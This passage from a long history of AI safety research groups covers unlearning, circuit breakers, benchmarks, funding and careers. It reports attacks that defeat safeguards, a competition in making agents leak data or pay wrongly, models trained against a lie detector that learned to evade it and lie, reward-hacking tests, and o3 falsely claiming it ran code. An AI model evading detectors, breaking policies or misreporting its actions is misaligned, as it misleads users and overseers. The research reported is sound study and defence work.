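The researchers can also change the activations while the model is running. Adding 2v gives (2.2, 3.6) and raises the reading to 4.2. Subtracting 2.2v gives (−0.32, 0.24) and lowers the reading to 0, which removes whatever information lay in that direction. A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got 31% right. Adding a fixed honesty direction raised this only to 34%. Computing a new direction for each question raised it to 48%, but required running the model several times per question. In another experiment, making a model "happier" made it more likely to follow harmful instructions, so a direction can affect behaviour not obviously related to its name.

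The method has some of the problems that DeepMind's researchers found in contrast-consistent search. Because the model is following an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, the direction might represent pretending, or the word "dishonest", as much as lying. But Zou and colleagues had better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because they changed the direction and saw the model's answers change. This makes the direction useful for control even if nobody knows exactly what it represents.

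### WMDP and unlearning

In March 2024, Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues, including researchers at Scale AI, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to test ways of removing knowledge from a model so that it can't explain how to make a weapon. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or needed for it, and the experts took out anything too sensitive to publish. The first version had 4,157 questions, and a later one had 3,668.

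They also developed an unlearning method, which works on a model's activations. They choose a random direction u and train the model to reduce

‖h(x_bad) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_ok) − h₀(x_ok)‖².

Here h₀ is the original model's activations and h the new model's. On hazardous text, x_bad, the first term pulls the activations towards a large meaningless vector, so later layers get no useful input. On ordinary text, x_ok, the second term keeps the activations as they were. The number c sets the size of that vector, and α sets how strongly the training protects ordinary knowledge.

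| Test of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost most of its advantage over guessing on WMDP, while its overall MMLU score barely fell. However, it did noticeably worse on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, subjects that doctors and security defenders also need to know.

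The method also appears to have hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of it, in one case by briefly training the model on a handful of unrelated examples. Hiding the knowledge may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it.

The centre's researchers tried to solve this in August 2024 with tamper-resistant safeguards. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model and rewarded the model for resisting. The defence held up well in their tests, but that December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the attack, or even to its random starting values, could defeat it. The early defences of image classifiers had the same weakness.

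### Circuit breakers

Researchers at the centre also worked on circuit breakers, the Carnegie Mellon group's defence against harmful answers. The unlearning method pulls activations towards a particular random direction, while circuit breakers only penalise activations for pointing the same way as they did before training, which proved easier to train. A second penalty preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Its weight grows during training as the first penalty's weight shrinks, so the model learns to break off harmful answers early in training.

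The average success rate of a set of automated attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on a version of Llama 3. The models' scores on a test of ordinary conversation fell by about 1% or less. According to the Center for AI Safety, participants in a public competition with cash prizes needed about 20,000 attempts to break a model trained this way.

That is impressive, but one successful attack can spread quickly once somebody posts it. Skilled people at Scale AI later succeeded much more often over conversations of several turns. In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler showed that an attack the original researchers had tested could succeed every time after small changes. The attack alters the numbers a model receives instead of the words, which requires the model's weights, so circuit breakers seem more useful for protecting closed models than open-weight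 ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the best models were scoring close to the maximum on MMLU, which Hendrycks had co-written as a student. That September, the centre and Scale AI launched a harder replacement, offering $500,000 for questions at the edge of human knowledge. They would pay $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

Each question had to have one clear answer that a program or another model could check. The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if they answered correctly. People made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 produced questions that the models got wrong, which went to human reviewers. One published question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. The final set has 2,500 questions, about two fifths of them mathematical.

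| Model | Date reported | Score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | about 3% |
| o1 | January 2025 | about 9% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 44.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% |

Developers have released stronger models since April 2026, so the best score is probably higher now. Models also score higher when they can search the web, though some of the questions and answers are now online.

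The first scores exaggerated how little the models knew, because the organisers had removed every question the models could answer. The rise since then reflects real improvement, but some of the official answers are wrong, so a perfect model may score well below 100%. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers checked those subjects themselves and put the figure at about 18%. FutureHouse blamed the review process, which didn't require reviewers to fully verify a question writer's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes.

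### Safetywashing

The Center for AI Safety labels Humanity's Last Exam a "capability benchmark" in *AI Safety Research*, its list of publications. The centre is careful to distinguish capabilities from safety because of a July 2024 study by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, who used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues collected many models' scores on standard capability tests, including MMLU. They used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score per model, which accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

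ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank the same on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A benchmark with a correlation that high mostly shows which model is more capable.

Many safety benchmarks failed because their scores correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA and for ETHICS, a 2020 test by Hendrycks, Collin Burns, Jacob Steinhardt and others that asks models to judge everyday moral situations. A more capable model knows more about what people consider wrong, but it may not behave any better. GPQA also failed as a measure of progress in oversight, although it was designed for experiments with human judges.

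Sometimes the result depended on the choice of formula. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right half the time and always reports 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second (lower is better), because it also reflects accuracy. In the study, the Brier score had a correlation above 0.9 with capability, while calibration error had only a weak one.

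Some of the centre's newer benchmarks were better at separating safety from capability. Scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist automated attacks, had little connection with capability. According to the Center for AI Safety, the American and British AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. More capable models did worse on WMDP because they had more hazardous knowledge, so the benchmark did not make a model look safer just because it was more capable.

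The study gives a good reason to spend limited safety funding on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. But a high correlation across models doesn't prove that only capability can raise a score. Representation engineering raised Llama 2's TruthfulQA score without making the model larger or training it further. The correlation could also break down in future models, as one did in the traffic simulation when larger networks suddenly did worse on the true reward. Benchmarks that the study found to correlate strongly with capability may therefore still be worth running.

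MASK, a benchmark from March 2025, was partly a response to the problem with TruthfulQA. It measures honesty by first eliciting a model's beliefs without pressure to lie, then pressuring the model to contradict them. A false answer that matches the model's beliefs doesn't count as a lie. The Center for AI Safety reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that representation engineering made models more honest.

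### Work of 2025 and 2026

Much of the centre's newer work measures what AI systems can do in practice. On the Virology Capabilities Test (April 2025), a set of practical laboratory questions, expert virologists averaged about 22% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. In the Remote Labor Index (October 2025), AI agents attempted real freelance projects, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Together, the results show why it is unwise to judge a model by exams alone.

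Also in October 2025, Hendrycks, Dawn Song and 31 others proposed defining artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Equal weights make the score easy to calculate, but a system with almost no long-term memory could still score 90% despite being a poor substitute for a person in most jobs.

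In April 2026, Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues studied what they call functional wellbeing in language models. They used several measures of which experiences models treat as good or bad, and the measures agreed more closely in larger models. Models tried to end bad experiences when they could. Attempts to bypass their safeguards lowered their wellbeing scores, while kindness and creative work raised them. The researchers don't claim that the models are conscious. Since developers train models on human writing and then shape how they talk about themselves, the agreement between measures could also come from imitation.

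A May 2026 paper studied political bias that consists of treating similar requests differently, which no single answer can reveal. CheatBench, released on September 28, 2026, tests for reward hacking, one of the original *Concrete Problems*. It gives agents hard assignments and chances to cheat, such as hidden answers or another agent's submission, and researchers then examine what the agents did.

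The centre has also moved towards national security. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale's founder Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival close to dominance in AI, and that this threat could deter a race much as nuclear weapons deter war. Such deterrence would require each state to know how far the others had got, which is harder with software than with missiles. In June 2026 the centre founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington, led by a former naval officer, to connect AI developers with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, according to the centre's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026).

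### The extinction statement and legislation

In May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 people had signed it when TIME published its profile that year, and the centre now counts over 700. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was short enough for people to sign even if they disagreed about how AI might cause extinction or what to do about it.

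Britain's prime minister replied that his government was looking at the matter carefully, and the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in a speech. The centre credits the statement with making extinction risk a respectable subject. It surely helped, but politicians would probably have taken up the subject anyway, because ChatGPT had come out six months before and Hinton had left Google that same month to warn about AI.

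American charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying, so the centre has a sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, that works on legislation. In 2024 the fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by how people used them. In 2025 he signed a milder bill by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require audits. The fund also claims credit for $10 million in federal funding for the US AI Safety Institute.

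### Criticisms

During the debate over SB 1047, critics pointed out that Hendrycks had a stake in Kolter and Fredrikson's AI security company, Gray Swan. A law requiring audits might have brought the company customers. After this criticism, Hendrycks announced in July 2024 that he would give up the stake, and he challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

Hendrycks's work for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to judge. He became its safety adviser in 2023, shortly after a warning in his own newsletter that a new Musk company would increase competition and leave less time for safety. He told TIME that he still believed the warning, but expected xAI to become a leading company with or without him and preferred to help make its systems safe. He takes a $1 annual salary and holds no equity. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) still listed him in the role in April. He has also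 advised Scale AI, the centre's partner on several benchmarks, for $1 a year.

These terms address the worry about money, but not the worry that an independent critic's name might make a company look safer than it is. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety test results. Samuel Marks, by then at Anthropic, called this reckless. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The company published a report the next month. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI would have tested less or published later without him. The centre's links to xAI have since grown closer, because Devin Kim, the centre's president since June 2026, previously led work on training tools for the Grok models.

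Other critics, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, object that the emphasis on extinction draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes, and flatters companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. Hendrycks answered in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring either present or future harms would be reckless. Still, he has made claims that nobody knows how to check, such as telling TIME that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity.

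Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. People who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one kind of risk. It doesn't show whether work on one kind has drawn grants and researchers' time, which are more limited than public concern, away from the other.

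## FAR.AI, Transluce and Gray Swan

Other researchers from the university groups founded two nonprofits and a company. Adam Gleave, who attacked Go programs as a doctoral student at Berkeley, runs the nonprofit FAR.AI. Jacob Steinhardt kept his Berkeley professorship when he co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon started the company Gray Swan.

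### Reasons for leaving the university form

In the letter that introduced Transluce in October 2024, Steinhardt and his co-founder Sarah Schwettmann argued that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own models' safety, because they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The two founders wanted to build open-source tools for inspecting models, so that anyone could check the tools too.

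That is an argument for independence from companies, which a university already has. A university's main shortage is engineers. Transluce's job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, offered $250,000 to $500,000, while an Open Phil AI fellow received a stipend of $40,000 a year. In its appeal to donors in late 2025, Transluce said it planned to spend about 60% of the money on expanding its research, including more engineers, an infrastructure team and ten times as much computing.

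Gleave's organisation gives a similar reason. In *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, it promises researchers the rigour of a leading AI company, the pace of a startup and the mission of a nonprofit. It also runs events for researchers and policymakers and a shared office in Berkeley, which a computer science department would have little reason to do.

Kolter and Fredrikson had a commercial reason for founding Gray Swan. According to Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, they saw a gap between the weaknesses their research had uncovered and the protection that businesses could buy. A bank that relies on a published defence needs somebody to keep it working, and the professor who published it may have moved on.

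### FAR.AI and lie detectors

Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in July 2022, before Gleave finished his doctorate. By late 2023 it had 12 staff and had produced 13 papers, according to Longterm Wiki. Kindora, which compiles charities' tax filings, reports 2023 revenue of $8.1 million and expenses of $2.8 million. Impala's *FAR AI INC* lists revenue of $24.3 million and a budget of $7.1 million, apparently for a later year.

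FAR.AI has since announced over $30 million in commitments from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Some of this money may already appear in its filings, but $30 million would cover about four years at a budget of $7.1 million. FAR.AI can therefore plan projects about as long as a doctorate without depending on one student to finish them.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Gleave studied what happens when developers use a lie detector during training. Such a detector reads a model's activations and estimates whether its answer is deceptive. Developers could use it to warn the people who compare answers for RLHF, but the model might learn to lie in ways the detector misses.

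A made-up example shows why. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of 1, a lie that nobody notices earns 2, and a lie that the detector catches earns −1. If the detector catches 80% of lies, a lie earns an average of

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4,

so honesty pays. But if the model finds a kind of lie that the detector catches only 20% of the time, that lie earns 1.4, and training will favour it.

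Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained models with the detector's help. Some models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model keeps generating new answers, learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Models trained with DPO, the Stanford method, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the model has less chance to find lies that fool the detector.

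The exact percentages probably depend on the dataset, which the researchers made for this purpose. More generally, a company that trains against its lie detector may no longer be able to trust the detector as a test.

A well-equipped doctoral group could have done this study, so it isn't strong evidence that FAR.AI needed to be a separate organisation. Gleave's next project may be better evidence. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a plan to build models with sophisticated hidden behaviours and then develop tools that find and remove them. Both are large pieces of work, and the second can't start properly until the first has succeeded, which would be difficult for a student who needs a paper every year.

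### Transluce and its investigator agents

Steinhardt is Transluce's chief executive, and Schwettmann, who came from MIT, is its chief scientist. In late 2025, the laboratory was trying to raise $11 million. About 20% of its funding was then earned revenue, and most of the rest came from donors. Transluce's *Research* lists 29 reports and announcements between October 2024 and November 2026.

Transluce can publish findings faster than the conference system allows. On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released its o3 model, Transluce published its tests of an earlier version. The model's responses often included false claims that it had taken actions such as running code on a laptop. Transluce maintains Docent, a program for analysing records of what AI agents did. By late 2025 more than 25 organisations had used it, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Docent needs the kind of long-term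 upkeep that Stanford could not sustain for HELM. Transluce also develops tests for harmful manipulation as a contractor to the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules for general-purpose AI models.

One of its main research projects is about finding bad behaviour before users do. It's easy to give a model a prompt and see what it answers, but hard to find a prompt that leads to a particular answer. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one language model, the investigator, to find such prompts for another, the target. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The training had three stages:

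1. The researchers gave the target ordinary prompts and recorded its answers. They then trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the answer.
2. The investigator wrote several prompts for each answer they wanted. They used DPO to make it favour the prompts that made this answer most likely.
3. They repeated the second stage, penalising prompts like those from earlier rounds.

The third stage was necessary because the investigator often found a trivial solution. If the researchers wanted the target to write "over the lazy dog", the investigator could simply ask it to repeat those words. They therefore changed the reward for a prompt x and a wanted answer y to

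log p(y|x) − λ log q(x|y).

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the target gives the answer, and q(x|y) is the probability that investigators from earlier rounds would write the prompt. In one experiment λ was 0.5. Suppose that a prompt asking the target to repeat the answer has log p = −0.5 and log q = −2, while the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps" has log p = −1 and log q = −8. The first prompt is more likely to produce the answer, but its reward is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, while the reward for the second is −1 + 4 = 3. The new investigator will therefore learn to write prompts like the second.

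Most bad behaviour can be described but has no exact wording. For such behaviour, one model first wrote an answer that fitted the description, and the investigator then looked for a prompt that would produce it. The researchers tried this on 3,600 false claims from TruthfulQA, such as the claim that red makes bulls angry, and on 3,804 descriptions of disturbed behaviour from a psychiatric manual. For each one, the investigator wrote 25 prompts and the researchers tested the most promising.

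| Training of the investigator | False claims produced | Disturbed behaviours produced |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| First stage and one round of DPO | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All rounds combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the success came from the first stage, and the elaborate third stage added little. Taking 25 prompts from each of three rounds raised the rate for false claims to 93%, but some of that gain probably came from making 75 attempts instead of 25. The third stage did more to increase variety, which matters to a tester who wants to know all the ways a model can fail.

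The 85% figure is also generous. The target model itself judged whether its answers fitted the description. One successful prompt was a first-person account of turning into a vampire, which the target continued with invented details about vampire saliva. Li and colleagues counted this as a false claim, but most readers would call it fiction. The figure measures how often an investigator can find some prompt that satisfies the judge, and an ordinary user would see such answers much less often.

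Transluce also uses models to explain what happens inside other models. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Steinhardt told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that ChatGPT does this job rather badly, but that a smaller model trained only for this task can do it well.

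A catalogue of neurons is useful only if individual neurons can be interpreted. Many researchers had doubted this and used sparse autoencoders instead, which are extra networks that split a model's activations into simpler parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own neurons can give equally sparse explanations. This makes the catalogue look more worthwhile than it did in 2024.

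### Gray Swan and its public competitions

Kolter and Fredrikson founded Gray Swan in 2024. The business directory *Gray Swan AI* also lists Andy Zou, their doctoral student, as a founder. Fredrikson is chief executive and Kolter is chief scientist. In May 2026 the company raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona and had more than 20 customers, according to Link.

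Gray Swan sells one program that blocks dangerous behaviour by AI agents and another that tests agents automatically. It also runs the Arena, where members of the public compete to make AI systems break their rules. Link reported more than 15,000 participants, while Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* reports over 23,000. Few professors could recruit and pay so many testers or get AI companies to supply the systems. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have cited Gray Swan's work in 11 recent system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

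In spring 2025 Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition in attacking AI agents. Zou and colleagues described it that July in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants tried to make 22 agents break a policy in 44 realistic situations, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

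That is only about one attempt in 30, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1-in-30 chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in 10 attempts about 29% of the time, and in 100 attempts about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and some agents are harder to break. Still, when the researchers made a benchmark from the successful attempts and tested 19 models on it, nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer.

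Gray Swan sells protection against such attacks, so the result was good for its business. But a government institute was involved and participants made a very large number of attempts, so the result is hard to dismiss on those grounds. It still provides little evidence of how often deployed agents fail, because the participants were competing for prizes in scenarios the organisers had designed.

### Access and money

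Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders have few reliable ways to check leading AI companies' safety claims. Organisations like FAR.AI, Transluce and Gray Swan could help, but Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* objects that outside evaluators depend on the companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms.

Transluce published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under the agreement, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, and examine the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' reasoning in full.

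In return, OpenAI approves the staff members and decides whether they get any further access they ask for. It can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. This last condition could matter most, because a company's newest model is usually internal for a while, and the public would not learn of a problem Transluce found in it.

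Transluce responds that it will publicly disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the uncensored findings and can also hear complaints. OpenAI made Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, chair of that committee in 2024. If he still holds the post, he will help judge disputes between Transluce and OpenAI, which uses Gray Swan's tests.

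Transluce avoids taking money directly from AI companies, but personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Many employees of these companies own shares in them, so a damaging report could cost a donor money. Transluce says that the donations had no conditions and that no funder may control what it publishes. It bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a significant financial interest, and says it has never done a paid evaluation.

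These rules deal well with individual staff members' conflicts of interest. They can't remove the organisation's interest in keeping its donors, but publishing the percentages lets readers judge. Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and promises to follow the forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations (Transluce, *Governance*). A shared standard is better than none, although an evaluator that helps write one can influence how strict it is.

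FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropy to stay independent. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation are at the top of Kindora's list of FAR.AI's donors. The original donors to these funders can stay anonymous, as with the Center for AI Safety, so some may work for AI companies.

In its funding announcement, Gray Swan promotes its closeness to AI developers, claiming more trust and access than any other AI security firm. That access is valuable, but Gray Swan also needs these developers as customers, so it has a reason to be tactful about them.

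Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. An evaluator would then depend less on the company it was testing, but still on the industry.

### Publication and professors' time

Unlike a doctoral student, Gray Swan has a commercial reason to withhold some results. It trains its products on more than a million records of attacks from the Arena, which competitors would like to have. Withholding the records also keeps them from attackers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision to withhold them was made for commercial or safety reasons.

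Transluce has almost the opposite policy. It wants to publish its tools so that others can improve them. A reader of its founding letter objected that developers would then train their models to do well on any public measure. An evaluator that kept its tests private, the reader added, could count how many times a company had tried them. Transluce had already said that it would test its methods in public on open-weight models before taking them to companies. Public testing helps establish whether the methods work but doesn't stop developers from training against them.

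The need to attract donors can also distort what a nonprofit publishes. In its fundraising appeal, Transluce boasted that its o3 report had received more views on social media than OpenAI's announcement. The findings deserved attention, but a laboratory that raises money this way has some reason to prefer striking examples to careful but dull measurements.

The most direct loss to a university is its professors' time. Gleave held no faculty post, but Steinhardt and Fredrikson are both professors and chief executives. None of the three professors seems to have said publicly how he divides his time. Steinhardt's conference papers from 2025 show that he continued doing research, but they don't show how often he met with his students.

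Some students benefit from the arrangement. Neil Chowdhury, a lead researcher on the investigator agents, was affiliated with both MIT and Transluce, and Xiang Lisa Li, the paper's first author, was at Stanford. They could work with professional research staff on a project that still produced an academic paper. At Berkeley, the students Steinhardt co-advises can go to another professor when he is busy running Transluce.

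## Where the trained researchers went

Most of the people these groups trained took jobs at AI companies, safety nonprofits or other universities, and few founded an organisation. Several of the groups' professors also went to work for companies.

### The Berkeley centre's graduates

In September 2026 the people page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI listed 15 former doctoral students. Five worked at safety nonprofits, four at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one at Meta and two at other companies, and three were professors. The table adds three graduates missing from that list and marks them with an asterisk.

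| Researcher | Doctoral years | Last known post | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR.AI, founder | September 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety, executive director | June 2026 |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | FAR.AI, head of community | September 2026 |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | MATS, research manager | September 2026 |
| Lawrence Chan | Not given | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | September 2026 |
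| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind | September 2026 |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind | September 2026 |
| Scott Emmons* | Not given | Google DeepMind | September 2026 |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI, model safety team | September 2026 |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Meta | September 2026 |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise, a self-driving car company | Out of date |
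| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Hortus AI, chief executive | September 2026 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford, professor | September 2026 |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Princeton, professor | September 2026 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | MIT, professor | September 2026 |
| Andrea Bajcsy* | Finished 2022–23 | Carnegie Mellon, professor | May 2023 |
| Paria Rashidinejad* | Finished 2022–23 | Berkeley, postdoc | September 2026 |

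The page lists Emmons as an affiliate, and Russell named Bajcsy and Rashidinejad as recent graduates in 2023. Some entries are older than the page's date. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and then absorbed the company, so Kurutach's entry can't be current. Gates's entry lists a job at FAR.AI and then describes a Stanford postdoc as upcoming. The page also describes Filan and Chan as still working on their doctorates, so the "alumni" may include people who left without finishing.

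The list of current students has the same problem. Johannes Treutlein was publishing from Anthropic by March 2025 and Erik Jenner from Google DeepMind by July 2025, each about three years after starting at Berkeley.

These graduates went to companies less often than people with AI doctorates usually do. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Eight of the 18 people in the table, or 44%, are at companies. The four professors and one postdoc make up 28%, which is close to the usual academic share around 2020. So the nonprofits seem to have drawn people away from companies rather than from professorships. The comparison is rough, because Ahmed and colleagues counted first jobs and the table mostly gives later ones.

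The centre's former postdocs were more likely to stay in universities. Karthika Mohan and Erdem Bıyık both became professors, Bıyık at the University of Southern California, while Alex Turner joined Google DeepMind.

### Steinhardt's students and the Open Phil AI Fellows

Jacob Steinhardt's students are harder to follow because he advised many of them jointly with other professors. Of his students other than Hendrycks, Collin Burns went to OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Alexander Wei went to OpenAI. Erik Jones was publishing from Anthropic by February 2025. Jean-Stanislas Denain joined Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The current posts of at least three others, Ruiqi Zhong, Meena Jagadeesan and Frances Ding, are unclear.

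Most of Open Philanthropy's 41 fellows have had time to finish their doctorates. The table lists their last known positions, mostly from records from 2024 to 2026.

| Last known post | Fellows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or leader of an academic research group | 9 | Aditi Raghunathan (Carnegie Mellon), Peter Henderson (Princeton), Zhijing Jin (Toronto) |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta | 9 | Ethan Perez (Anthropic), Clare Lyle (Google DeepMind), Noam Brown (OpenAI) |
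| Another company, usually their own | 6 | Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Cody Coleman (Coactive AI) |
| Safety nonprofit | 3 | Hendrycks, Gleave, Dami Choi (Transluce) |
| Unknown | 14 | Michael Janner, Daniel Kunin |

The number of professors is a minimum, because some of the 14 may still be students and others have probably taken academic posts. Five of the nine people at large companies went to Anthropic. A fellowship in AI safety is poor evidence of a career in it. Among the fellows, Brown worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Gomez co-founded a company that sells language models to businesses.

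At New York University, researchers' destinations differed by career stage. He He's November 2024 list of former group members includes three people who finished doctorates that year. Yanda Chen went to Anthropic, Richard Pang to Meta and Trieu Trinh to Google DeepMind. All three postdocs on the list became professors, including Shi Feng, whom He He and Samuel Bowman had co-advised. A postdoc is normally a step towards a faculty job, so people who wanted to work in industry had probably already left.

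### Three careers

Rohin Shah's advisers at Berkeley were Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. According to CHAI, he worked on systems that pursue what their users intend, even when the users specify something else. A 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues returns to the vase in *Concrete Problems*. If a robot finds an intact vase standing where people walk, they have probably been avoiding it, so they probably care about it. The method uses Bayes' rule:

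P(θ | s) ∝ P(s | θ) · P(θ)

Here θ is what people want and s is the state of the room when the robot finds it. To calculate P(s | θ), the method adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to that state. In a made-up example, the robot at first thinks it equally likely that people care about the vase and that they don't. The vase would still be intact with probability 0.95 if they care and 0.3 if they don't. After seeing it intact, the robot should think there is a 0.95/(0.95 + 0.3) = 76% chance that they care. The first version of the method ran only in very small simulated worlds and needed an accurate model of how they worked.

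Shah accepted a job at DeepMind as he finished his studies in 2020. By 2024 he was one of the leaders of its work on the safety of very advanced AI, and in April 2025 he was first author on the company's 145-page technical plan for that work. The plan combines better supervision during training with monitoring and restrictions in case the training fails. As a student he had also started the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised other people's research every week. It lapsed in 2022.

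Collin Burns left the university much sooner. Open Philanthropy described him as an incoming doctoral student in 2021, and he joined OpenAI in 2023. There he led a study of a problem close to his Berkeley work on finding true answers inside a model: whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor that makes mistakes. He and his colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and measured

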